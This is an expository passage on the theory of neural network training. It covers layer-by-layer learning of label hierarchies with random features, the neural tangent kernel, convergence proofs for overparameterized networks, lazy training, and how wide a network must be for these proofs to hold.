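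### Repeating the argument through depth

A single frozen layer can learn only functions with a moderate norm in one fixed kernel space. Daniely's 2026 ICML paper stacks many such layers to learn a wider range of functions. Each layer computes random features of the previous layer's predictions, so a function that is complicated in terms of the input may be simple in terms of those predictions.

Every example has J labels, each 1 or −1, which form a hierarchy. Each label on the first level is the sign of a polynomial in the input, and each label on a later level is the sign of a polynomial in the labels one level below. In an image, for instance, labels for curves and dark regions might determine a label for a leaf. The polynomials have degree at most q and are at least 1 in absolute value on every example. Any function of q labels meets these conditions. For example, "a and b" equals (a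 + b + ab − 1)/2. The algorithm is not given the level of each label.

**The network.** It consists of residual blocks, which add a correction to their input:

z → z + Vσ(Wz + b).

The inner weights W and b are random and fixed. The outer weights V start at zero, and training adjusts them one block at a time, from first to last. The first block omits the term z because it turns the d inputs into J numbers, and a fixed orthogonal matrix at the end produces the J predictions. While one block trains, all later blocks still have V = 0 and pass their input on unchanged. Each new prediction is therefore the old one plus a weighted sum of random features, so finding the weights is again a convex problem if the loss is convex.

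**Why random neurons can compute polynomials.** Let the biases have variance β² and the entries of W variance (1 − β²)/J. If β is close to 1, the kernel of the random neurons is approximately

k(x, y) ≈ Σₛ aₛ² ((1 − β²)(x · y)/J + β²)ˢ,

where the numbers aₛ are the coefficients of σ in the Hermite polynomials, a standard family of polynomials for Gaussian variables. Multiplying out a power s ≥ q produces every product of up to q coordinates, so the kernel space approximately contains every polynomial of degree q. Some aₛ with s ≥ q is nonzero because Daniely assumes that σ is bounded and not constant, which rules out polynomials. It also rules out the ReLU. If the polynomial's coefficient vector has length A, the squared kernel norm is at most of order A²(J/(1 − β²))^q. It grows quickly with the number of labels and the degree.

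### How the loss shrinks from block to block

The polynomials must also tolerate errors in the labels below them. Suppose that the polynomial times the correct label stays between 1 and U even when each of its inputs is off by up to ξ. Dividing the polynomial by U then gives predictions of the right sign with a size between 1/U and 1. The proof has three steps:

1. **The first block learns the first level.** Random features approximate the rescaled polynomials closely enough that some weights give every training example a small loss. Convex training does at least as well, up to a small optimization error. The resulting average loss is so low that no training example can have the wrong sign.
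2. **Later blocks sharpen correct predictions.** A prediction of 0.1 has the right sign if the label is 1, but the next level's polynomial expects inputs close to 1 or −1. The cubic 1.5z − 0.5z³ moves a correct prediction towards 1 or −1, and random neurons can approximate it. Each further block therefore multiplies the loss by at most e^(−γ), apart from the optimization error, where γ = min(1/U, ξ)/32.
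3. **The next level becomes learnable.** Once all predictions for one level are within ξ of the correct labels, the labels on the next level are simple functions of the current predictions. The next block learns them as in step 1, and the process repeats.

Blocks that work on a higher level also keep improving the lower ones, because training minimizes the sum of the losses for all labels.

In the main theorem, the hierarchy has r levels. The number of blocks H must exceed r times ⌈ln(8n/ξ)/γ⌉ + 1, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Training must also bring the gradient close enough to zero. Then a suitable β and a width of order

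m = (A + 1)⁴ J^(2q)/γ^(4+2q),

up to logarithms and constants that depend on σ and q, are enough to predict every label of every training example correctly with high probability. The probability that a new example has any wrong label is at most of order H²mJ/n, again up to logarithms. Daniely also extends the theorem to images and text, where each position has its own labels, which depend on nearby positions.

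For fixed q, all of these quantities are polynomial in the size of the problem, but they are very large. If each label depends on two others, Daniely's lemmas allow A = 2, U = 3 and ξ = 1/8, so γ = 1/256. With 1,000 training examples, the theorem requires 2,835 blocks per level. With 100 labels, the formula gives a width of about 10²⁹, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Much of this comes from the proof. Seven exact applications of the cubic would move a prediction from 1/12, the smallest size guaranteed after step 1, to above 7/8, which is close enough for the next level. But a trained block minimizes the total loss and need not apply the cubic to each prediction, so the proof can use only the slow guaranteed decrease in the loss. Using Bernstein's inequality in the truncation lemma would reduce the width to roughly its square root, about 4 × 10¹⁴.

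The bound for new examples is useful only if n is much larger than H²mJ. The network has about HmJ trained weights, so the bound is useful only when there are more examples than trained weights, which is the opposite of the overparameterized setting.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem allows more depth than earlier guarantees, which, according to Daniely, covered only functions that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute. For any circuit of polynomial size, one can construct a hierarchy whose labels include the circuit's output. If the labels include the value of every gate, learning the circuit reduces to learning many small functions, each from correct examples.

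The result therefore depends heavily on the labels, and Daniely names this extremely strong supervision as one of its more inherent limits. Each training example must come with all of its labels, whereas in practice an image usually has only one, such as "dog", although "animal" also applies. Other algorithms can learn these hierarchies efficiently from one positive label per example, but it is not known whether gradient methods on neural networks can.

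To argue that detailed labels could arise naturally, Daniely models a teacher as a circuit with d gates per layer. The teacher does not reveal the gates, but provides labels that are each a majority vote over k randomly chosen gates. With somewhat more than k²d ln|X| such labels per layer, where |X| is the number of possible inputs, a suitable hierarchy exists with high probability. The theorem is about a simplified teacher, and Daniely leaves the empirical question of whether real datasets have such a hierarchy to future work.

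Daniely also lists technical restrictions. The output matrix must be orthogonal, and the number of labels must equal the dimension of the vectors passed between blocks. The loss is non-standard. It is infinite if a prediction has the wrong sign or exceeds 1 in absolute value, and it combines a penalty for predictions below 1/(2U) with a much weaker one for predictions below 1 − ξ/2. The first penalty gets the signs right, and the second then keeps pushing predictions towards 1 or −1.

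The other inherent limit is training one layer at a time. In practice, all layers usually train together. Daniely expects joint training to work better, partly because later layers can use a feature as soon as it is good enough, even if earlier layers are still training.

### Learning a hierarchy from the final label alone

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) later shows that intermediate labels are unnecessary for one family of hierarchies, in which a tree of rules generates strings from a label. The label expands into a short group of symbols, each symbol expands into another group, and so on down to the input. Training uses only the final string and the label at the top.

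The network has one layer for each level of the tree, trained in order from the input upwards. Each layer applies random Fourier features to a group of neighbouring symbols, and ridge regression fits the output weights to predict the final label from the first group alone. This prediction is poor, but it is enough to show which groups are interchangeable. Groups from the same hidden symbol imply the same probabilities for the label, so the layer gives them nearly the same output, while groups from different hidden symbols usually imply different probabilities. The next layer can therefore use these outputs in place of the hidden symbols.

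The random features here approximate a narrow Gaussian kernel, so the feature vectors of different groups are nearly perpendicular. Such a kernel predicts poorly between data points, but this is not a drawback because the same groups recur throughout the data and the layer does not have to predict for unfamiliar ones.

If each symbol has v possible expansions, each into s symbols, and the tree has r levels, the number of examples deep networks need grows roughly as v^r. For shallow networks, the conjectured number grows as v^(s^r). With v = 4, s = 2 and r = 3, these are 64 and 65,536, ignoring other factors. Ren and colleagues prove the bound for deep networks, but the one for shallow networks is based on heuristic arguments and experiments. Their network also has the tree's branching pattern built in, so it has to learn only the rules.

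Ren and colleagues give three conditions under which training layer by layer is enough. The final label must correlate with the lower-level features, fitting the label must reveal those features in a usable form, and a lower layer must not fit parts of the target that belong to higher layers. If the last condition fails, later layers cannot correct the error because the lower layers are already fixed.

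## Training all the weights of a wide network

In practice, gradient descent changes the hidden weights as well as the output weights. The features then change during training, and the squared error is no longer a convex function of the weights. The analysis can still use random features because the hidden weights of a very wide network barely move, so the network stays close to its linear approximation at the starting weights. This approximation is a random feature model whose features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights.

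### Linearizing the network

Number the hidden units by r, so that the network computes

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ · x).

If training moves each hidden weight vector from its random start wᵣ to wᵣ + Δᵣ, the output changes, to first order, by

(1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ′(wᵣ · x) (x · Δᵣ),

where σ′ is the derivative of σ. This expression is linear in the movements Δᵣ. The linearized network is therefore the initial output plus a random feature model, with features aσ′(w · x)x and trained weights Δᵣ. For the ReLU, σ′ is the step function, so the features are a copy of the input, with the sign and size of a, if the unit is active and zero if it is not.

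The linearization of a ReLU unit is exact until w · x changes sign. If w · x falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the unit and its linearization both fall by 0.1. If w · x falls from 0.05 to −0.05, the ReLU stops at 0 while the linearization goes on to −0.05. Comparing the two models therefore requires counting the units that switch on or off.

Few units switch in a wide network. Suppose there is one input of length 1, every output weight is 1 or −1, and training the hidden weights has to raise the output by 1. Gradient descent moves all active units by the same distance, each in the direction that raises the output. About half the units are active, so each has to move by about 2/√m. With 10,000 units, this distance is 0.02, while w · x has a typical size of 1. About 40 units, or 0.4%, start with w · x close enough to zero to switch off. With a million units, the distance is 0.002 and only 0.04% switch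 off. The output still changes by 1 because the many small changes all raise it.

### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, defined the kernel that belongs to these features. For any network, it is

k(x, y) = Σₚ (∂f(x)/∂p) (∂f(y)/∂p),

where p runs over all the trained weights. In a two-layer network, the hidden weights and the output weights contribute separate terms:

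(x · y) (1/m) Σᵣ aᵣ² σ′(wᵣ · x) σ′(wᵣ · y) and (1/m) Σᵣ σ(wᵣ · x) σ(wᵣ · y).

The second term is the kernel of the frozen hidden layer. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) points out that both terms are random feature kernels, because each is an average over independent units.

Jacot and colleagues begin with the random feature model of Rahimi and Recht, in which gradient descent on the weights changes the function exactly as a kernel method with k_N would. Gradient descent changes a neural network's function in the same way, with the tangent kernel in place of k_N. But the tangent kernel depends on the current weights, so it is random at the start and varies during training. Jacot and colleagues prove that, as the width goes to infinity, the kernel at the start converges to a fixed kernel and, if σ has a bounded second derivative, stays there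 for any fixed training time.

These theorems also cover deep networks. If k_L is the limiting kernel of a network with L layers of weights, the next one is

k_{L+1}(x, y) = k_L(x, y) · E[σ′(g(x)) σ′(g(y))] + E[σ(g(x)) σ(g(y))] + β²,

where g is a random Gaussian function that describes a unit's input in the last hidden layer, and β sets the size of the biases. The product comes from training the earlier layers, and the rest comes from training the last one. In a deep network of finite width, however, the kernel is no longer an average over independent draws, because all the units in a layer receive the same random outputs from the layer below.

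According to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), the tangent kernel has revived the study of kernel regression, since results about kernels carry over to sufficiently wide networks. The limit theorems of Jacot and colleagues do not specify a sufficient width, and the second theorem excludes the ReLU.

### An equation for the training error

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) proved in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* that gradient descent trains a two-layer ReLU network of finite width to fit any labels exactly. Li and Liang had proved a similar result for classification earlier that year, but the width they required grew as the target error shrank.

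In the main theorem of Du and colleagues, the inputs have length 1 and the labels are bounded. The hidden weights start as standard Gaussian vectors, and each output weight is 1 or −1 at random. Training changes only the hidden weights, which is the reverse of the frozen-layer model. Let e(t) be the vector of errors on the training points at time t, and consider very small steps first. Each weight vector moves at a velocity of

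−(1/√m) aᵣ Σⱼ eⱼ(t) xⱼ,

where the sum covers the training points on which unit r is active. Substituting these velocities into the rate of change of the predictions gives

de/dt = −K_m(t) e(t).

The entry of K_m(t) for the points xᵢ and xⱼ is xᵢ · xⱼ times the fraction of hidden units that are active on both. The error follows the same equation as for a frozen layer, except that the Gram matrix can now change during training. If the matrix's smallest eigenvalue stays above a positive constant, the error still falls exponentially.

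### The Gram matrix at the start

At infinite width, the Gram matrix at the start of training is K, with the entries (xᵢ · xⱼ)(1 − θᵢⱼ/π)/2 given earlier, where θᵢⱼ is the angle between xᵢ and xⱼ. The smallest eigenvalue of K, written λ₀, is at most 1/2 because the diagonal entries are 1/2.

Du and colleagues prove that λ₀ is positive if no two inputs are parallel, which also rules out mirror images. Suppose that cᵀKc = 0 for some coefficients c. Since cᵀKc is the average squared length of the vector

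F(w) = Σᵢ cᵢ xᵢ · [w · xᵢ ≥ 0],

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, F(w) must be zero for almost every w. As in the earlier proof that K_N is invertible, F jumps when w crosses the plane w · xᵢ = 0, here by cᵢxᵢ. The planes are all different because no two inputs are parallel, so F can be zero on both sides of each plane only if every cᵢ is zero. How large λ₀ is depends on the separation of the inputs, as described earlier.

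The next step is ordinary random-feature approximation. As with a frozen layer, bounding the error in every entry of the Gram matrix keeps the smallest eigenvalue of K_m(0) at or above 3λ₀/4. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds once

m ≥ (8n²/λ₀²) ln(n(n + 1)/δ),

which is of order (n²/λ₀²) ln(n/δ). For n = 1,000, λ₀ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 15 billion hidden units.

The matrix Chernoff inequality reduces this to (32n/λ₀) ln(n/δ), or about 3.7 million. A lemma of Karhadkar and colleagues has the same form up to constants, with n replaced by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products xᵢ · xⱼ. This eigenvalue is at most n and can be much smaller if the inputs point in many different directions.

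### Small movements switch few units

The matrix K_m(t) changes only when units switch between active and inactive. Suppose every weight vector stays within a distance R of its start. Since the inputs have length 1, a unit can switch for input xᵢ only if |wᵣ(0) · xᵢ| is at most R. The product wᵣ(0) · xᵢ is a standard Gaussian, so the probability that a given unit can switch for xᵢ is at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R.

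An entry of the Gram matrix involves two inputs, so its expected change is at most 4R/√(2π). Du and colleagues add up these changes over all n² entries and apply Markov's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sum is at most

4n²R/(√(2π) δ).

The sum of the absolute changes in the entries is an upper limit on the change in any eigenvalue. To keep this change below λ₀/4, it is enough that

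R = √(2π) δλ₀/(16n²).

In the example, R is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The bound holds for all movements within R at once. This is necessary because the trained weights depend on the starting weights, so the proof can't treat the final activations as a new independent draw.

### Fast learning keeps the movements small

Now suppose that the smallest eigenvalue of K_m(t) has stayed at or above λ₀/2 up to some time. The squared error then falls at least as fast as exp(−λ₀t), so

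‖e(t)‖ ≤ exp(−λ₀t/2) ‖e(0)‖.

By the formula for its velocity, each weight vector moves at a speed of at most √(n/m) ‖e(t)‖. Since the error falls exponentially, the total distance is finite even if training never stops. Adding up the speed over time gives at most

R′ = 2√n ‖e(0)‖/(λ₀√m).

The width appears only in the denominator, so each weight moves less in a wider network. Learning does not slow down, because λ₀ does not depend on the width.

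### Why the argument is not circular

The last two steps are circular, because the proof that the weights move little relies on the Gram matrix staying well conditioned, and that was proved only for weights that move little. Du and colleagues resolve this by making the network wide enough that R′ is smaller than R.

Suppose some weight vector eventually moves a distance R, and consider the first time this happens. Until then, every weight vector was within R of its start, so the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix was at least λ₀/2. The error therefore fell exponentially, and no weight vector can have moved by more than R′. But R′ is less than R, which is a contradiction. No weight vector ever moves a distance R, so the Gram matrix stays well conditioned and the error falls exponentially throughout training.

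The weights start at distance zero and move continuously, so they would have to reach the edge of the safe region before leaving it, and the gap between R′ and R prevents them from reaching it.

When steps have finite size, the proof uses induction instead of the argument about the first time. If the error has fallen geometrically so far, the weights are still close to their start, so the next step also reduces the error. A step could carry a unit across its switching point, so the proof treats the few units that might switch separately and bounds their total effect. With a step size h of order λ₀/n², each step multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − hλ₀/2. The number of steps is then of order (n²/λ₀²) ln(1/ε), or 100 million times the logarithm in the example. According to Zou and Gu's *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Wu and colleagues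 later reduced the factor n²/λ₀² to n/λ₀, the same as for a frozen layer.

Training the output weights as well adds the Gram matrix of the ReLU features to K_m(t), which cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue of K_m(t). The proof must also show that the output weights stay close to their initial values, which adds only a logarithmic factor to the required width.

### Where the huge width comes from

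It remains to find the width at which R′ is less than R. If the labels are 1 or −1, the average of ‖e(0)‖² is 1.5n, because the initial output has a mean square of 1/2. By Markov's inequality, ‖e(0)‖² is at most 1.5n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Substituting this into R′ < R gives

m > 244 n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

Du and colleagues state the theorem without the constant, with a required width of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³). The table compares the requirements for n = 1,000, λ₀ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

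| Part of the proof | Hidden units required | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Random-feature approximation, entry by entry | (8n²/λ₀²) ln(n(n + 1)/δ) | 15 billion |
| Random-feature approximation, by the Chernoff inequality | (32n/λ₀) ln(n/δ) | 3.7 million |
| Control of weight movement | 244 n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) | 2 × 10³⁰ |

Even without the constant, the last requirement is 10²⁸ hidden units for 1,000 data points. Almost all of this comes from controlling how far the weights move. Reducing the width needed for the random-feature step alone, for example from 15 billion to 3.7 million, would not change the width the theorem requires.

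The high powers arise because R′ shrinks only as 1/√m, so the width must grow as the square of the other factors in the condition. The radius R is proportional to δλ₀/n², so 1/R² contributes n⁴/(λ₀²δ²). For a fixed width, the distance R′ is proportional to √n‖e(0)‖/λ₀, and its square contributes the remaining n²/(λ₀²δ).

Much of the required width is an artefact of the proof, which assumes that changes in all n² entries of the Gram matrix could combine to lower one eigenvalue, and which uses Markov's inequality twice. Raising δ from 0.01 to 0.1 would reduce the width by a factor of 1,000. Du and colleagues say they used only the simplest probability inequalities to keep the proof clean. They expected sharper ones to reduce the width, and later papers did reduce it.

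Du and colleagues also trained networks of different widths on 1,000 random points from a 1,000-dimensional sphere, with random Gaussian labels. In wider networks, the error fell faster, fewer activations switched and the largest movement of any weight vector was smaller, as expected from the proof. For such data, a rough calculation gives λ₀ ≈ 0.25, so the theorem requires more than 10²⁰ hidden units, even ignoring the constant factor and the dependence on δ. The experiments therefore support the mechanism of the proof, but only at widths far below those the theorem covers.

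### The first extensions to deep networks

In November 2018, three papers extended the result to deep networks. In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) replace the assumption that λ₀ is positive with the simpler assumption that any two inputs are at least s apart. They scale the inputs to length 1 and fix the last coordinate at 1/√2, which acts as a bias and ensures that no input is the negative of another. They train only the hidden layers and leave the input and output layers at their random initial values.

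With L hidden layers, the theorem requires a width polynomial in n, L and 1/s, whatever the input dimension. Gradient descent then reduces the squared error to ε in a number of steps proportional to ln(1/ε)/s², times a polynomial in n and L. The proof has four parts:

1. **Signals at the start.** The ReLU removes about half of a signal's squared length in each layer, and random weights with variance 2/m restore it. Signals therefore neither explode nor vanish, and the outputs for two different inputs stay a distance of order s apart in every layer.
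2. **Stability.** If no layer's weight matrix changes by more than ω in spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector, at most a fraction of order ω^(2/3)L of the units in each layer switch. As in the two-layer proof, this holds for all such changes at once.
3. **Large gradients.** Near the starting weights, the squared length of the gradient is at least the loss times a number of order ms/n², for a single output. Gradient descent therefore cannot stall there unless the loss is zero.
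4. **Progress at every step.** The ReLU has a kink, so the usual smoothness condition for gradient descent fails. A weaker condition holds, and its extra term matters less as the width grows.

The lower bound on the gradient serves the same purpose as λ₀. The squared length of the gradient equals eᵀKe, where K is the Gram matrix of the tangent kernel at the current weights, so a lower bound on λmin(K) would imply a similar result.

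The main difficulty is keeping the bounds from growing exponentially with depth. A single layer can stretch some vectors by a factor of about 2, so bounding each layer separately would give a factor of 2^L for L layers. Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead bound the combined effect of many layers. They also prove that the trained network stays close to its tangent kernel at finite width. Their bound on the relative change in the kernel is proportional to ω^(1/3), where ω, the distance the weights move, is proportional to 1/√m for a network of width m. Halving the bound therefore requires a network 64 times as wide.

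The theorem also covers stochastic gradient descent, convolutional and residual networks, and other loss functions. Stochastic gradient descent usually converges more slowly than full gradient descent because its gradients are noisy, but here the noise disappears as training proceeds because the network can fit all the examples at once.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues did not try to keep the powers small in the width they require, which Zou and Gu give as n²⁴L¹²/s⁸, up to logarithms and the number of outputs. For 1,000 points, n²⁴ alone is 10⁷². Zou and Gu also show that λ₀ is at least of order s/n², so the two-layer width of Du and colleagues becomes n¹⁴/s⁴.

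*Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du et al., 2018) extended the Gram-matrix argument to deep networks. Its theorem covers smooth activations but not the ReLU. For ordinary fully connected networks, it requires a width of order 2^(O(L))n⁴/λmin⁴, where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of a Gram matrix defined layer by layer. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that the theorem does not show how small this eigenvalue can be.

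Zou, Cao and colleagues (2018) studied binary classification in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*. They assumed only that inputs with different labels are at least s apart. Two nearly identical inputs with the same label make the Gram matrix almost singular, but the proof still works because their gradients point in similar directions and cannot cancel. For large datasets, this assumption is more realistic than requiring all inputs to be well separated, because the smallest distance between any two random points shrinks as n grows, while s stays fixed if a gap separates the classes.

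For some loss functions, the width in this theorem depends on the target loss ε. For the standard cross-entropy loss, the width grows in proportion to 1/ε. This loss never reaches zero at finite weights, so lowering it further always requires moving the weights more.

A more recent proof for deep ReLU networks avoids the Gram matrix. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, compare the trained weights W(t) with fixed reference weights W* that lie near the start and have a low loss. A wide network is almost linear in its weights there, so a convex loss stays almost convex. A step of size h therefore satisfies

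‖W(t + 1) − W*‖² ≤ ‖W(t) − W*‖² − h · loss(W(t)) + 3h · loss(W*).

Summing over T steps bounds the average loss by 3 · loss(W*) + ‖W(0) − W*‖²/(hT). This bound resembles the earlier guarantee for a frozen layer with labels from a function of bounded norm, and neither requires a positive λ₀. This helps with large datasets because, as Li and colleagues note, λ₀ tends to zero as n grows.

### Lazy training and the scale of the output

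Chizat and colleagues argue that the closeness to a linear model comes from the scale of the output and not from the number of weights as such. They call training lazy if the network and its linearization follow nearly the same path until training stops. For the squared error, this happens if

κ = (initial error) × (size of the second derivative)/(size of the first derivative)²

is much smaller than 1, where the derivatives are those of the model's output with respect to its weights. The first derivative determines how far the weights have to move to fit the data, and the second determines how much the features change along the way.

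Multiplying the model's output by α multiplies both derivatives by α. If the initial output is zero, the initial error does not change, so κ falls as 1/α. Almost any smooth model can therefore become lazy, even one with a single weight. One example is the model α(w² − 1), trained from w = 1 to output 1. If α = 1, training ends at w = 1.41, and the derivative has grown by 41%. If α = 100, training ends at w = 1.005, and the derivative has grown by only 0.5%.

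Chizat and colleagues prove that if a model can fit any labels with weights near their starting values, a large enough α makes the error fall exponentially. As in the proof by Du and colleagues, the derivatives remain well conditioned within some radius of the starting weights, and for large α the weights stay within that radius. If the model has too few weights to fit all the labels, lazy training converges to a local minimum, which may not be the best fit.

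In a two-layer network, the factor in front of the sum over hidden units sets the scale. If this factor is α(m), the average of κ is at most of order

1/√m + 1/(mα(m)).

With the factor 1/√m, as in the proofs above, κ shrinks as the network grows, so very wide networks are lazy. With the factor 1/m, the second term does not shrink. In the earlier one-input example, each active unit then has to move by about 2 at any width, so the features can change substantially. Chizat and colleagues describe 1/m as the critical scaling, at which infinitely wide networks still have nonlinear training dynamics.

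The size of the initial weights has a similar effect. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling all the weights multiplies the output by four. Initializing the units in pairs with equal hidden weights and opposite output weights makes the initial output zero.

Chizat and colleagues tested the effect on new data. They trained networks with 50 hidden units on 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, with labels from a network with three units. The test error rose with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at the error of the linearized model. In a second experiment, they increased the width. The networks performed poorly on test data with the factor 1/√m, but their test error stayed fairly close to zero with 1/m.

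They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, using networks seven or eight times as wide as the usual versions. To make training lazy, they multiplied the networks' output by 10⁷, and every unit then kept its initial activation pattern.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, linearized | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| VGG-11, linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% |
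| Random features, from earlier work | not given | 84.2% |
| VGG-11, standard training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet, standard training | 99.4% | 91.0% |

The linearized networks did not even fit their training data, although they had far more weights than examples. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, which slows training.

Part of the accuracy gap in the table also comes from poor conditioning rather than from fixing the features. Other researchers designed a linearized network to avoid this problem, and it reached 77.4%, still well below standard training. Chizat and colleagues accept that sufficiently wide networks become lazy under the usual random initialization, but they conclude that the networks that perform well in practice are far from this limit.

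## How wide the network must be

For 1,000 data points with λ₀ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the theorem of Du and colleagues requires on the order of 10²⁸ hidden units. Counting parameters gives a far lower limit. For n data points in d dimensions, a two-layer network with m hidden units has md hidden weights and needs about n of them to fit arbitrary labels. Its width must therefore be at least about n/d, which is ten units for 1,000 points in 100 dimensions. The width needed in practice is much closer to this lower figure. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2022) cites experiments in which roughly a million parameters were enough to fit random labels on 50,000 images, about 20 parameters per image. Later proofs narrow the gap, usually by assuming more about the data, the activation or the starting weights.

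### Sharper estimates in the same proof

The radius R within which Du and colleagues kept every weight vector was of order δλ₀/n², because their proof adds up the changes in all n² entries of the Gram matrix and uses Markov's inequality. Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, keep the proof and improve these estimates. The hidden units start independently of one another, so Bernstein's inequality shows that, with high probability, every entry changes by at most a constant times R. The root of the sum of squared changes is then of order nR instead of n²R, and it still limits the change in any eigenvalue. R can therefore be of order λ₀/n, and the required width falls to order

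n⁴ ln³(n/δ)/λ₀⁴.

In the example, this is about 10¹⁹. The smaller power of n and the logarithm in place of 1/δ³ each reduce the required width by a factor of about a million, and the logarithms increase it by a factor of about 1,500.

Song and Yang reduce the required width from order n⁴ to order n² by bounding whole matrices instead of single entries, but only for inputs that are nearly perpendicular to one another. The velocity of a weight vector is a sum of inputs multiplied by their errors. If all the inputs point the same way, this sum can be √n times as long as the error vector, but if they are nearly perpendicular, it is at most about as long. This removes one factor of n from the width. The second factor is removed because the off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix contain the small factor xᵢ · xⱼ and so change very little.

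Random inputs are close enough to perpendicular only if d is at least of order n. For smaller d, Razborov's *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks* (2022) gives the widths that several earlier theorems require when the inputs are uniform on the sphere and λ₀ stays above a constant. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Song and Yang's theorem then requires a width of n⁴/d², which is 10⁸ for 1,000 points in 100 dimensions.

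### Bounding the movement of all weights together

*Towards moderate overparameterization* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) uses the Jacobian J, the n-by-md matrix of derivatives of the predictions with respect to the hidden weights. The Gram matrix is JJᵀ, so its smallest eigenvalue is the square of J's smallest singular value.

The first gain comes from measuring the movement of all the weights as one vector. For very small steps, the weights move at speed ‖Jᵀe‖, where e is the error vector, and ‖e‖ falls at the rate ‖Jᵀe‖²/‖e‖. As long as the smallest eigenvalue is at least λ₀/2, this rate is at least √(λ₀/2) times the speed. Every unit of distance therefore lowers the error by at least √(λ₀/2), and the total distance D satisfies

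D ≤ √(2/λ₀) ‖e(0)‖,

which is of order √(n/λ₀). The bound of Du and colleagues for each weight vector separately would allow a total of order n/λ₀.

The next step is to ask how much J can change over this distance. Let X be the n-by-d matrix of inputs and ‖X‖ its largest singular value. If σ has a bounded second derivative, the change in J is at most a constant times ‖X‖D/√m. Keeping it well below √λ₀ takes a width of order

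n‖X‖²/λ₀².

For n random points on the sphere, with n between d and a constant times d², ‖X‖² is of order n/d and λ₀ is of order 1. The width is then of order n²/d, which gives about n² parameters in total. For 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, n²/d is 10,000 units. Gradient descent needs on the order of (n/d) ln(1/ε) steps.

ReLU networks must be wider because the ReLU's derivative jumps. For a given input and a small distance r, a fraction of about 0.8r of the units start within r of their switching point. Any other unit has to move farther than r to switch, and at most D²/r² units can do so if the weights move a total distance D. Choosing r to balance these two groups shows that at most a fraction of order (D²/m)^(1/3) of the units switch. The change in J is at most ‖X‖ times the square root of this fraction, so the width must be of order n‖X‖⁶/λ₀⁴. For random points, this is n⁴/d³, the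 rate that Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove. In the example, it is a million units.

This calculation is pessimistic because it allows for every input undergoing the largest possible number of switches at once. Razborov shows that training could leave the neighbourhood of the linear model either through many switches overall or through many switches concentrated on a few inputs. Up to logarithms, a width of order n⁴/d⁴ rules out the first and a width of order n rules out the second. The larger of these widths is therefore enough, and in the example it is 10,000 units. Once d exceeds n^(3/4), a width of about n suffices. The result also covers ordinary gradient descent on both layers. Razborov's experiments with synthetic data suggest that the true requirement is much lower, possibly almost as low as the parameter count.

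### Each hidden unit supplies d features

In all these proofs, a large width both makes the random features accurate and keeps the weights from moving far. Daniely (2019) instead keeps the movements small by scaling up the output, as in the lazy training of Chizat and colleagues. The hidden units start in the cancelling pairs described earlier, with output weights B and −B, and a large enough B brings training as close as one likes to training the linearized network. The network then only needs to be wide enough to make the random features accurate.

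Each of the network's m units supplies d features, for a total of md. If the inputs are spread evenly over all directions, these features make the average approximation error as small as md independent features would, as described earlier. But fitting every label requires a small error at every point.

Daniely proves that the md features are as useful for this too, up to logarithms, when the data are n random points on the sphere with random labels of 1 or −1 and n is a fixed power of d. The proof starts from the function

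f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)^p.

Two random points typically have an inner product of order 1/√d, so for a large enough fixed power p, the other points contribute almost nothing to f(xⱼ), which is therefore close to yⱼ. The squared norm of f is of order n. The general approximation bound controls only the average error, so using it to guarantee a fit at every point would require about n³ parameters.

We can remove this excess by looking more closely at the coefficient function. Its value v(w) is a sum of n inputs with random signs, so its length is about √n. But its inner product with any one data point is only about √(n/d), because the inputs are nearly perpendicular and the signs are random. Averaging over m units reduces the error at every point to order √(n/(md)), again up to logarithms, so a width slightly above n/d is enough.

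The theorem applies to stochastic gradient descent with the hinge loss and to most common activations, including the ReLU. Classifying all but a fraction ε of the points correctly takes on the order of n/ε² steps, up to logarithmic factors. Classifying every point correctly requires ε < 1/n, and therefore about n³ steps. Daniely leaves open whether the same width is enough with standard initialization, which uses smaller output weights.

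### About n parameters for arbitrary labels

For arbitrary labels and random inputs, the matrix Chernoff bound already gives nearly the right width for the linearized network. With ‖X‖² in place of n, as in the lemma of Karhadkar and colleagues, it keeps the smallest eigenvalue at or above λ₀/2 with probability at least 1 − δ once

m ≥ 8 (‖X‖²/λ₀) ln(n/δ).

Since ‖X‖² is of order n/d, this width is of order n/d times a logarithm. But the constants are large. With λ₀ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 16,000 units for 1,000 points in 100 dimensions.

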